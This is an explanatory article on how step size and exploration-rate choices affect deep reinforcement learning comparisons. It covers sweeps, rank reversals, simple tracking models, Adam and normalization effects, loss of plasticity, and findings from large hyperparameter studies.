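# How step size and exploration rate affect comparisons between deep reinforcement learning agents

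## Step size, exploration rate and the hyperparameter sweep

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) together with the next state. For example, an agent that plays a video game sees the screen, presses a button and collects points. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out by trying. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this.

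Hyperparameters are numbers that a designer sets before learning starts. Two of them matter in almost every algorithm. The step size, also called the learning rate, sets how much each update changes what the agent has learned. The exploration rate sets how often the agent tries an action other than the one it currently rates best. Researchers usually try several values of each, then compare algorithms using the values that scored best. How they choose those values can therefore affect which algorithm ranks highest.

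### The Q-learning update and ε-greedy exploration

Many algorithms work by keeping value estimates. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, corrects one of these estimates after every action. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The error in the old estimate is

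δ = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) stands for the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. The update is then

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

and α is the step size. If the old estimate was 2, the reward was 1, γ is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the error is 3.5. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves to 2.35. With α = 1 it jumps all the way to 5.5, which is fine if the target is reliable and bad if the reward was a fluke.

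A small step size α averages out noise but slows learning. If the target is fixed, an agent with α = 0.1 needs 22 updates to close 90% of the gap between its estimate and the target, and an agent with α = 0.01 needs 230. The length of an experiment therefore affects which step size looks good.

The Q-learning update doesn't specify how the agent chooses actions. Q-learning agents usually follow the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random among all the actions, including the top-rated one. With k actions, the agent therefore picks the top-rated one with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each of the others with probability ε/k. For four actions and ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 92.5% and 2.5%. In that case, an agent that already knows the best action still takes a worse one on 7.5% of its steps, while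 an agent with ε = 0 may settle early on a mediocre action and never discover the better one.

### Deep agents: DQN, PPO and SAC

Q-learning originally stored one number for every pair of state and action, which is impractical when the state is a screen full of pixels. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one value estimate per action. It stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so that successive updates do not all use nearly identical frames. An older copy of the network, the target network, supplies the max term in the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its purpose as slowing down a moving target, since otherwise every update would also shift the value that the next update aims for. An optimizer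 uses the errors to change the network's weights. The original DQN used RMSProp, and many later versions use Adam, which scales the change to each weight by running averages of that weight's recent gradients. Adam still multiplies each change by the step size α, so the designer still has to choose α. DQN explores by the ε-greedy rule, usually with an ε that starts at or near 1 and falls during training, so the designer also has to choose its starting value, final value and speed of decline.

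*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. PPO clips the objective so that moving those probabilities far from their old values in an update brings no extra gain. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also trains a network that chooses actions partly at random, but it learns from a replay memory, as DQN does, using value estimates. Its objective is reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are.

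Neither PPO nor SAC has an ε-greedy exploration rate. The nearest equivalent in PPO is the entropy coefficient, the weight on an optional bonus for randomness. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes such a bonus as favouring a policy that succeeds "while acting as randomly as possible". The corresponding weight in SAC is the temperature, which *Learning Visual Tracking and Reaching with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the main hyperparameter to tune. Many implementations of SAC adjust the temperature during training to hold entropy near a target, so the designer chooses the target instead. An ε of 0.1 means the same thing in every environment, but an entropy weight balances randomness against reward, so if the rewards become ten times larger, the same weight produces less exploration.

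The symbols ε and α can mean something other than exploration rate and step size. In the PPO paper, ε is the width of the clip, typically 0.2. In much writing on SAC, α is the temperature.

### Running a sweep and reading the curve

A setting assigns a value to every hyperparameter the designer varies, and a sweep runs an algorithm at many settings. For example, a designer who pairs each of five step sizes for DQN (0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01) with each of three exploration rates (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) has 15 settings to run. Results also depend on the network's random starting weights and the random actions, so the designer repeats each setting with ten random seeds. That makes 150 runs for one algorithm in one environment, or 150 million steps if each run lasts a million steps.

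The designer then averages the ten scores at each setting and keeps the setting with the highest average. A careful designer uses a two-stage procedure and measures the chosen setting again with new seeds. Each competing algorithm needs its own sweep. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to experimental method, asks for the same number of settings for each algorithm as a minimum condition of fairness. For example, if one algorithm has two hyperparameters and is tested with three values of the first and two of the second, it gets six settings, so an algorithm with one hyperparameter should be tested with six values.

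Researchers also have to choose how to compute the score. One common score is the average reward over the whole run, which researchers call the area under the learning curve, or AUC. Another is the average over only the last part of the run. AUC favours agents that learn quickly, while the final average favours those that perform well by the end. This choice changed the winner in the PPO paper, where Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average reward over all of training, but on the same runs ACER won 28 and PPO 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

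A sensitivity curve is a natural way to show the results of a sweep. It plots score against step size, usually with step size on a logarithmic scale because the values tried differ by constant factors. The curve is typically a hump, because the agent learns too slowly to get far before the run ends when the step size is too small, and its updates overshoot when the step size is too large, making learning erratic or causing it to break down. If lower scores are better, as when the score is an error, the curve is U-shaped instead. An algorithm with a wide, flat hump performs well across a broad range of step sizes, while one with a narrow hump will probably need to be tuned again for a new environment.

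Patterson and colleagues warn that if the best score on such a curve sits at the end of the range, the true peak may lie outside it, and the experimenter should widen the range and run again. They also warn that if the score changes sharply between neighbouring values, the grid may be too coarse near the peak. When the sweep also covers the exploration rate, each point can show the score at one fixed ε or at whichever ε worked best for that step size. The second curve can never lie below the first and often looks flatter, because ε is retuned at every point, which the curve itself does not show.

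### How the choice of setting changes the winner

In this invented example, algorithm A has a high, narrow peak, and algorithm B has a lower, broad one. The numbers are average scores, and higher is better.

| Step size | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 5 | 20 | 45 | 90 | 15 | 35 |
| Algorithm B | 50 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 57 |

Algorithm A beats B by 90 to 70 when each uses its best step size. B wins by 70 to 45 when both use 0.001, a plausible default, and by 57 to 35 when results are averaged over the grid. A change of winner caused by the settings, or by how someone chose them, is called a rank reversal.

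All three results are correct, but they measure different things: how well each algorithm does after tuning, how well it does at one particular value, and how well it does for a user who picks a value from the range blindly. The second comparison is perhaps the hardest to defend, even though it looks the most even-handed, because the same step size can produce updates of different sizes in different algorithms. A step size of 0.5 can be sensible for a table of Q-values and far too large for a network trained with Adam.

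The choice of grid also affects the comparison. If the experimenter had tried only 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, A's scores would have been 5, 45 and 15, and B would have won even with each agent at its best step size in the grid. The check for a peak at the edge would not have detected the problem, because A's peak would have been in the middle. How meaningful an average is also depends on the range of step sizes it covers. With a grid of only 0.001 and 0.003, A would have had the better average, 67.5 to 65.

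Published tables contain the same ingredients. Schulman and colleagues tested their clipped objective against alternatives that penalize large changes of the policy, on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. With clip widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, a small hump. The best penalty scored 0.74. So clipping won with its best width, and it would have lost had the team tried only 0.3. (The hyperparameter here is the clip width, not the step size, but the logic carries over.)

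Patterson and colleagues show how borrowed default hyperparameters can mislead, using a simple Q-learning agent they call DeepQ. They compared it on Lunar Lander, a small simulated landing task, with a freely available DQN whose hyperparameters came from another environment. DeepQ looked much better. When they retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, its performance rose sharply, and the apparent conclusion about the two algorithms no longer held. This mistake tends to favour the new method, because its designers know it well and have usually spent months adjusting it, while the baseline runs with whatever values came with the code.

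Tuning every hyperparameter of a deep reinforcement learning agent is impractical. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 3 hyperparameters in Q-learning (the step size, ε and the discount factor), 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. PPO has 24 and SAC 22. These counts exclude the size and shape of the networks. With five values for each hyperparameter, a full grid has 125 settings for Q-learning and about 150 billion for DQN. Adkins and colleagues observe that many published results therefore rest on a mixture of default values and informal hand-tuning of a few important hyperparameters, such as the step size. Even a careful sweep of α and ε covers only a small fraction of the possible settings, and it leaves the other hyperparameters at values that may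 suit one algorithm better than another.

### Continual learning and loss of plasticity

So far we have assumed that the designer can tune for as long as the agent learns. That assumption becomes doubtful in continual reinforcement learning, which *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. They must keep learning because the world keeps changing or is too large for them to represent. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that an agent stops learning in this sense if it eventually adopts one fixed behaviour for good. The field is also called lifelong or non-stationary reinforcement learning, according to the review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020).

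Deep networks are prone to loss of plasticity, a decline in their ability to learn new things as training goes on. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old material. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make a simulated ant walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. On a long sequence of image-classification tasks, they also found that some step sizes performed well on the first two tasks but much worse later, eventually falling below a linear network. An experimenter who chose a step size based on the first few tasks could easily have picked one of these.

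## Theory: why no step size or exploration rate is best everywhere

A step size can work well at first and badly later. Some of the reasons are specific to neural networks, but others apply to any learner with a fixed step size. The best step size depends on how noisy the data are, how fast the world changes and how long the run lasts. The best exploration rate depends on how often the best action changes. Three small models with invented numbers illustrate these relationships, though real agents violate several of the models' assumptions.

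### Following a moving target

Suppose a learner estimates a single number, such as the value of one action. On every step it observes the true value plus random noise with variance s², and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it observed. The true value then drifts by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. If e is the error before one observation, the error before the next is

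e′ = (1 − α)e + α × noise − drift

The three parts are independent, so their variances add. A mean squared error of V becomes (1 − α)²V + α²s² + q, and it stops changing when

V = (α²s² + q) / (α(2 − α))

The s² term is noise that the learner has absorbed, and the q term is drift that it has not yet caught up with. A larger α increases the first and reduces the second. With s² = 1, the steady errors are:

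| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift (q = 0.0001) | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Fast drift (q = 0.01) | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.095 |

The smaller step size does better by a factor of five when the world changes slowly and worse by a factor of five when it changes quickly, with the order reversing at a q of about 0.001. As long as drift is small compared with noise, the best α is roughly √q/s, so it doubles when q quadruples.

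Whether the value drifts randomly or steadily also matters. Suppose it rises by 0.01 on every step, which is the same typical movement as in the slow world above. Random movements partly cancel out but steady ones don't, so the estimate trails the target by 0.01/α. With α = 0.01, the lag is 1 and the squared error is about 1.005. With α = 0.1, the squared error is about 0.063, so the larger step size is now more accurate, although it was less accurate when the value moved randomly at the same speed.

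Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, covers both kinds of movement with one bound. For a learner that observes its target directly, with independent noise, the total squared error over T steps is at most

D/α + αs²T/(2 − α) + W/α²

where D is the squared starting error and W is the sum of the squared movements of the target. The terms stand for the starting error, the noise and the lag. Balancing the last two gives a step size that grows with the cube root of W/(s²T). It is a cube root here, and not a square root, because the bound has to hold for steady climbs as well as random wandering. Khodadadian also proves that, for a single number with Gaussian noise and a certain range of drift, no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it sees future observations. A constant step size can therefore be about as good as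 anything, but only if the designer knows the noise and the drift.

In reinforcement learning, the target moves even when the environment doesn't, because changing the policy changes the values the agent is estimating. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager*, a testbed for continual learning, that when an agent is too small to represent its world, the world often looks non-stationary to it, and its best approach is then to keep tracking. Successive observations also tend to have similar errors, so averaging removes less noise. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best step size in Khodadadian's bound falls by a factor of about 2.7. A Q-learning target also contains the agent's own estimate of later rewards, which slows learning. In a world with one state and a discount factor of 0.99, a step size of 0.1 closes only 0.1% of the gap to the true value per step.

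### How the length of the run changes the best step size

Now remove the drift and start the learner with an error of 1. After n steps its mean squared error is

(1 − α)²ⁿ + (1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ) × α/(2 − α)

again with s² = 1. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is noise.

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| After 10,000 steps | 0.005 | 0.053 |

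The learner with the larger step size stops improving by step 100, while the one with the smaller step size keeps improving and ends up ten times as accurate. Their errors cross at about 150 steps. A designer who tunes with 100-step runs will therefore pick the larger step size, 0.1, which is the wrong choice if the learner then runs for 10,000 steps. The crossing point also depends on how the error is scored. If the designer averages it over the whole run, as AUC does with reward, the larger step size stays ahead in runs of up to about 950 steps.

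Something similar happens in large networks. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) reports that the best learning rate for language models falls as training gets longer. It fell even when longer training only meant more passes over the same 25 billion tokens of text, which suggests that the cause is training length, not the amount of new data. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best rate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of training iterations, so training 100 times longer calls for a rate about ten times smaller. Both studies concern learning from a fixed body of text, but *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) also found that the best rate for DQN was lower on full-length runs than on short ones.

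Short runs can also favour step sizes that are too small. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, where they studied a learner with noisy gradients and many parameters, some of which affect the loss much more strongly than others. When they tuned real neural networks automatically with a horizon of 100 steps, the chosen learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

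A two-part version of the model shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner has already mastered one part of its task, so that this part starts with no error and only noise disturbs it. The other part starts with a squared error of 0.1 and has no noise, but the learner picks it up a thousand times more slowly. The total errors are:

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps | 0.104 | 0.151 |
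| After 10,000 steps | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| After 100,000 steps | 0.019 | 0.053 |

The small step size performs better at first because it damps the noise, and neither step size has made much progress on the slow part. The large step size then overtakes it by learning the slow part faster. Once both have learned everything, the small one performs better again. The bias of a short tuning run therefore depends on where the learner starts. A learner that is wrong about everything gains most from large steps, and this is probably the more common case when an agent starts from scratch. A learner that already knows the easy parts can look better with small steps, even if they keep it from improving further.

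### Exploration and the delay in noticing a change

The exploration rate involves a similar trade-off. Suppose an agent has four actions. One of them is the best, and taking any other costs one unit of reward. Every T steps, a different action becomes the best. An ε-greedy agent pays for this in two ways. Its random actions miss the best action three times out of four, which costs 0.75ε per step for as long as it runs. After a change, it also keeps taking the old action until it happens to try the new one. It does that with probability ε/4 on each step, so the wait averages 4/ε steps. Spread over the T steps between changes, the total loss per step is roughly

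L = 0.75ε + 4/(εT)

which is smallest when ε = 4/√(3T).

| | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.01 | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every 1,000 steps | 0.115 | 0.41 | 0.073 |
| Change every 250,000 steps | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The order flips again when changes come about 5,300 steps apart. The formula gives a loss that is somewhat too high when 4/ε is close to T, because the next change may arrive before the agent has detected the last one.

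Under the model's assumptions, all mistakes are equally bad, a single trial of the new action reveals the change, and the action the agent is already taking gives no hint of it. If that action suddenly stopped giving reward, the agent would notice without exploring. It is harder to notice that another action has become better, because the agent has to try that action to find out.

Theorists have studied this case in bandit problems, which have actions and rewards but only one state. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains why agents need forced exploration when rewards change. In most good algorithms for an unchanging bandit, the number of times the agent tries inferior actions grows logarithmically. The agent therefore tries them about as many times between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which is too rarely to catch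 a late change. A DQN schedule that lowers ε almost to zero has the same weakness.

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) gives a typical budget for forced exploration that grows with the square root of the product of the number of actions, the number of changes and the length of the run. The small model leads to the same scaling, since its best ε is proportional to 1/√T. Setting this budget requires knowing the number of changes in advance. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) avoids that requirement by raising the exploration rate after each detected change and then letting it fall until the next.

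The assumption that one trial is enough fails in environments where the agent has to travel. In Forager, the agent moves in four directions on a grid and collects mushrooms whose rewards can change over time. Finding out that a distant kind of mushroom has improved may take several moves in the right direction, while greedy actions keep moving the agent back. With ε = 0.1, an agent waits on average about 40 steps for one particular random move, about 1,600 for two in a row and about 65,000 for three. Raising ε is therefore an inefficient way to detect distant changes.

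### Why the two interact

The exploration rate affects which data the agent collects, and the step size affects how fast it learns from them. Suppose the estimated value of the new best action must move halfway from its old value to its new one before it exceeds the others. That takes 7 trials of the action with α = 0.1 and 69 with α = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 the agent tries the action every 40 steps, so the delays are 280 and 2,760 steps. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the delay is 2,800 steps, almost the same as with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

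If the agent needs n trials, the second term of the loss becomes 4n/(εT) and the best ε grows with the square root of n. With a change every 250,000 steps, the best ε is about 0.012 for α = 0.1 and about 0.038 for α = 0.01. So a designer who tunes ε but leaves α at a poor default will choose an ε that compensates for that default.

The exploration rate also affects the best step size. With ε = 0.1, an action that the agent takes only at random gets an update about every 40 steps, and its value drifts about 40 times between updates. In the slow world of the first model, the best α for that action is about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for an action that the agent takes all the time. With ε = 0.01, the best α for the randomly taken action rises to about 0.18. A single α can't suit both actions, and noise makes the compromise harder because a large α lets one lucky or unlucky reward change how the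 agent ranks the actions. If the agent wrongly ranks a good action too low, a small ε delays the correction.

### What Adam does to the step size

In a table of Q-values, the step size α is the fraction of the error that an update removes. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a network, the fraction a plain gradient update removes is roughly α times the squared length of the gradient. If that squared length is 50, a step size of 0.01 removes half the error. If it is 250, the same step size overshoots and leaves an error one and a half times as large in the other direction. The researchers instead choose the fraction and compute a new step size for every update. They report that with this method, agents that learn from each observation once, with no replay memory, often do as well as agents that have one.

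Adam deals with part of this problem. It changes each weight by

α m / (√v + c)

where m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and c is a small constant. (Papers usually write c as ε, but it has nothing to do with exploration.) Two further hyperparameters set how long these averages last. With the common values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v roughly the last 1,000. If the gradient is steady, m and √v are equal and the weight moves by α, however large or small the gradient is.

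A sudden change upsets this balance. Suppose the gradients shrink almost to zero as the network learns its task, then become large when the task changes. The average m adjusts within a few dozen steps, while v still mostly reflects the old, tiny gradients. If the new gradients all point the same way and c is negligible, the updates peak at 6.6 times their normal size after about 12 steps and are still about three times normal after 100. With β₂ = 0.9, the two averages would adjust at the same rate and the updates would never exceed α.

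In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) produced this failure in a simple experiment. They trained a network to memorize random labels for 5,000 images of handwritten digits, then drew new random labels and kept training. With a step size of 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam soon diverged. Most of the network's hidden units stopped working, and it failed at a task that a fresh network could have solved perfectly. They fixed this by lowering β₂ to 0.9 and adding 0.001 to v under the square root, so that gradients much smaller than about 0.03 no longer produced full-sized steps. The step size itself was not the problem, and a sweep over α alone would not have tested this remedy.

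Reinforcement learning agents often face such jumps, because the loss can change suddenly whenever DQN updates its target network. Lyle and colleagues note that DQN often uses a much larger c than the default in software libraries, and suggest that practitioners found stable values without knowing why they worked.

In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) have since bounded the tracking error of Adam and plain gradient descent when the target drifts. In their bounds, a larger β₁ averages out more noise, but stale gradients affect the updates for longer. A larger β₂ reduces the long-run error from fluctuations in v, but errors from a start or restart take longer to fade. A larger c makes Adam more stable and allows a larger α, but it shrinks the updates, so the network may adapt more slowly.

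The bounds suggest that Adam does better when noise dominates and that plain gradient descent may do better when drift dominates. Simulations on four problems, including a small neural network, showed the same pattern. Because a bound is only an upper limit on the error, much of the evidence comes from the simulations. In them, a change in the balance of noise and drift in the environment reversed the ranking of the two optimizers.

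### Normalization and weight growth

The effective step size can also change slowly while α stays constant. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. If all the weights feeding into such a layer double, the output stays the same, but an update of a given length changes the direction of the weights only half as much, so it has about half the effect. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, therefore divide the step size by the length of the weight vector to get an effective learning rate when the length of an update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, as is roughly true of Adam. For plain gradient descent, they divide by the length squared, because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. If the weights grow fivefold, the effective rate falls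 to about a fifth with Adam and to a twenty-fifth with plain gradient descent.

Weights usually grow during training, so the effective rate falls even when α is constant. Lyle and colleagues' method, Normalize-and-Project, adds normalization layers and regularly rescales the weights to their original length, which keeps the effective rate constant unless the designer lowers α. A constant effective rate often made Rainbow worse on Atari games, though it might be expected to help in reinforcement learning, where the targets keep moving. Performance recovered when the rate was explicitly lowered, linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, so Rainbow had depended on the unplanned decay caused by weight growth. Across 57 games, Normalize-and-Project with this schedule beat standard Rainbow, Rainbow with normalization alone, and Normalize-and-Project at a constant rate.

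The same decay is harmful when an agent has to keep learning. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence and then on all ten again, for 20 million frames each time. In the second round, standard Rainbow did poorly in every game, while the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as a freshly initialized network. The experimenters helped it by restarting the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule at every change of game, but a truly continual agent wouldn't know when to restart them.

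Two algorithms with the same α have different effective step sizes if their weights grow at different speeds, and a mitigation that limits weight growth also changes the step-size schedule. Lyle and colleagues added Normalize-and-Project to networks with a range of mitigations and trained them on image tasks whose labels kept changing. The differences between the mitigations shrank sharply, and in one of the two architectures they almost vanished. Some of the difference between published mitigations may therefore come from how they alter the effective step size. A short tuning run can't show this, because it ends before the weights have grown much.

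However, weight growth doesn't fully explain lost plasticity. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists several other ways large weights can do damage, including saturated units and a more sharply curved loss function. Among the 128 DQN agents that Lyle and colleagues trained in their 2023 study, those with larger weights lost more plasticity on one set of images and slightly less on another.

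### Where the simple models stop being a guide

The first two models use squared error to measure a learner's performance, but an agent's reward depends on which actions it chooses. If one action is worth 10 and the others 1, an error of 2 in an estimate won't change which action looks best, but if the values are 1.0 and 0.9, an error of 0.2 can. The best step size for tracking values may therefore differ from the best one for collecting reward, and only experiments can show by how much.

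A more serious gap is that the learner in these models responds to its millionth observation just as it did to its first, whereas a deep network may lose some of its ability to learn. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes the step size as a crucial factor in both causing and preventing this loss of plasticity, and cites earlier work suggesting that a larger step size can help by making the gradients more random. The tracking formula has no term for these effects, so the step size it gives could track well for a while and also damage the network.

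Abrupt changes show the difference most clearly. In Khodadadian's bound, a jump of size 1 adds 1 to W, while the same movement spread evenly over 100 steps adds 0.01. So gradual change is easier even for the simple learner, but that learner recovers from its twentieth jump as well as from its first. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) tested networks by moving from each task to the next either at once or in small stages. With 50 stages per change, accuracy stayed close to perfect. With abrupt changes, it fell significantly after 20 tasks on one benchmark and after 12 on another, so a designer who tuned on the first ten tasks would not have seen the drop.

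## Large sweeps: how far scores and rankings move

Simple models can explain why the best step size and exploration rate vary, but measuring how much this matters takes many training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) was an early warning. According to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), it pointed to differences between code bases, the importance of tuning and the large part that chance plays in results. For the 2020 paper, the team trained more than 250,000 agents to find out which design choices make a difference.

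Sweeps like this can support three findings that people often confuse: scores change with the setting, the best setting changes from one task to another, and the order of two algorithms changes, which is called a rank reversal. Only a rank reversal alters the conclusion of a comparison, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose two algorithms both score best with a step size of 0.001 on one task and 0.01 on another, and one of them is ten points ahead at every step size on both tasks. The scores and the best step size vary, but the ranking stays the same.

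### How far scores move

Andrychowicz and colleagues studied agents that learn from experience they have just collected, as PPO does. They wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices, from the loss function to the starting weights, and used it to train five simulated robots to hop, walk or run: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. When they set every choice at random, the agents learned little or nothing, probably because one bad value can prevent learning. So they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, keeping everything else close to the usual PPO values. They included Adam's learning rate in every group because they expected it to interact with many other choices.

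They ran each setting with three seeds for one or two million steps. Each setting's score was the median of its three runs, each averaged over all of training, so faster learning raised the score, as it does with AUC. To judge a particular value, such as a learning rate of 0.0003, they took all the settings that contained it and reported the score that only the top 5% exceeded. This is roughly the best score a designer could expect after fixing that value and trying about 20 random combinations of the other choices in the group.

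The learning rate greatly affected scores, though Adam's usual value of 0.0003 did well on all five robots. Lowering the rate steadily to zero during training helped on four of them, but only Ant gained much (15%). The agent's initial behaviour mattered more than the team expected. Starting with much smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network made the first actions almost independent of what the robot observes and raised the score on Humanoid by 66%.

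Andrychowicz and colleagues also found little difference between Adam and RMSProp. But they note that adding momentum of 0.9 to RMSProp makes its steps about ten times larger, so the learning rate has to change too. Comparing RMSProp with and without momentum at the same learning rate would mostly be a comparison of two step sizes.

A much more recent sweep instead covers algorithms that learn from recorded data. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten such algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force at a joint. Some of the algorithms imitate the recorded behaviour, while others, known as offline reinforcement learning algorithms, also use the recorded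 rewards to improve on it.

These algorithms don't act in the environment during training, so they have no exploration rate to tune, and the study can only provide evidence about the step size and other hyperparameters. The Atari data came from a trained PPO agent that sampled its actions from its own policy, so the amount of exploration in the data was fixed before the sweep began. Fixed data also remove one source of drift, because changes in the policy can't affect the data the agent learns from.

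For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues tried about 200 settings, choosing some at random and others with a search method that concentrates on promising regions. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the average score of a random policy and 1 is the average score of the person or program that produced the data. They summarized scores across datasets with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest.

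They tested six of the algorithms on 25 environments with three kinds of settings. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the defaults of a popular software library and 0.93 after tuning on each environment. They also built a set of improved defaults without using the test environments, by taking each hyperparameter's median value among the best 10% of settings on other environments. These defaults scored 0.70, which achieved about half of the gain from tuning.

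Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more across settings than across random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after removing outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Adding seeds therefore helps little when an experimenter has tried only a few settings. Once the experimenter has narrowed the search to good settings, it may be hard to tell a better setting from a luckier run.

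### Which hyperparameter matters most

Most of the algorithms that Omi and colleagues tested were sensitive to only one to three hyperparameters. The learning rate mattered most for all five algorithms they ran on 54 Atari games. In continuous control, a hyperparameter other than the learning rate mattered most overall for at least five of the ten algorithms. Three of the algorithms below were tested in both settings, and the most important hyperparameter for each differed between the two.

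| Algorithm | Leading hyperparameter on Atari | Leading hyperparameter in continuous control |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | Learning rate | Discount factor |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | Learning rate | Threshold for its penalty on optimistic values |
| Decision Transformer | Learning rate | Width of the network |
| ReBRAC | Not run | Weight that keeps actions close to the data |
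| Diffusion Policy | Not run | Number of diffusion steps |
| ACT | Not run | Learning rate |
| VQ-BeT | Not run | Learning rate |

Even where the learning rate mattered most overall, it did not matter most on every dataset. ACT and VQ-BeT are imitation methods that predict several actions at once. Omi and colleagues name five datasets for ACT, and four for VQ-BeT, where the most important setting was how many of those actions the agent carries out before it predicts again. Sweeping only the learning rate would have missed the main source of variation in these cases.

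These rankings depend on how Omi and colleagues measured sensitivity. For each hyperparameter, they computed Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the order of the runs by hyperparameter value matches their order by score. They took the absolute value and divided it by the total for all the algorithm's hyperparameters. On Atari, the learning rate accounted for 56% of the total for CQL, with a typical correlation of 0.66. For BCQ, its share was 39%, but the correlation was only 0.23, so a hyperparameter can rank first without having a strong effect.

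Spearman's correlation detects steady upward or downward trends, but scores usually rise and then fall as step size increases. If the rise and fall are symmetrical, the correlation is zero, however high the peak. In the invented example at the start, Algorithm A's scores range from 5 to 90, but their correlation with step size is only 0.4. The measure may therefore understate the importance of the learning rate, especially when the range of values is centred near the peak. Omi and colleagues checked whether extreme values were responsible for their results by dropping the 10% and then the 25% of runs nearest the ends of the ranges. The top-ranked hyperparameter stayed the same for every algorithm, but the correlation can still miss a hump after those runs are dropped.

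### How the best setting moves between tasks

The improved defaults suggest that good settings overlap only partly across tasks, since tuning on the task itself added an equal further gain. Good exploration settings also overlap only partly. PPO-style agents for continuous control explore by adding random variation to their actions, and Andrychowicz and colleagues tried four starting levels for its standard deviation: 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, where actions range from −1 to 1. The best level was 0.5 on four robots, but Hopper did better with a higher level. This difference remained even though the experiment also varied the learning rate, so each noise level could be paired with a suitable one.

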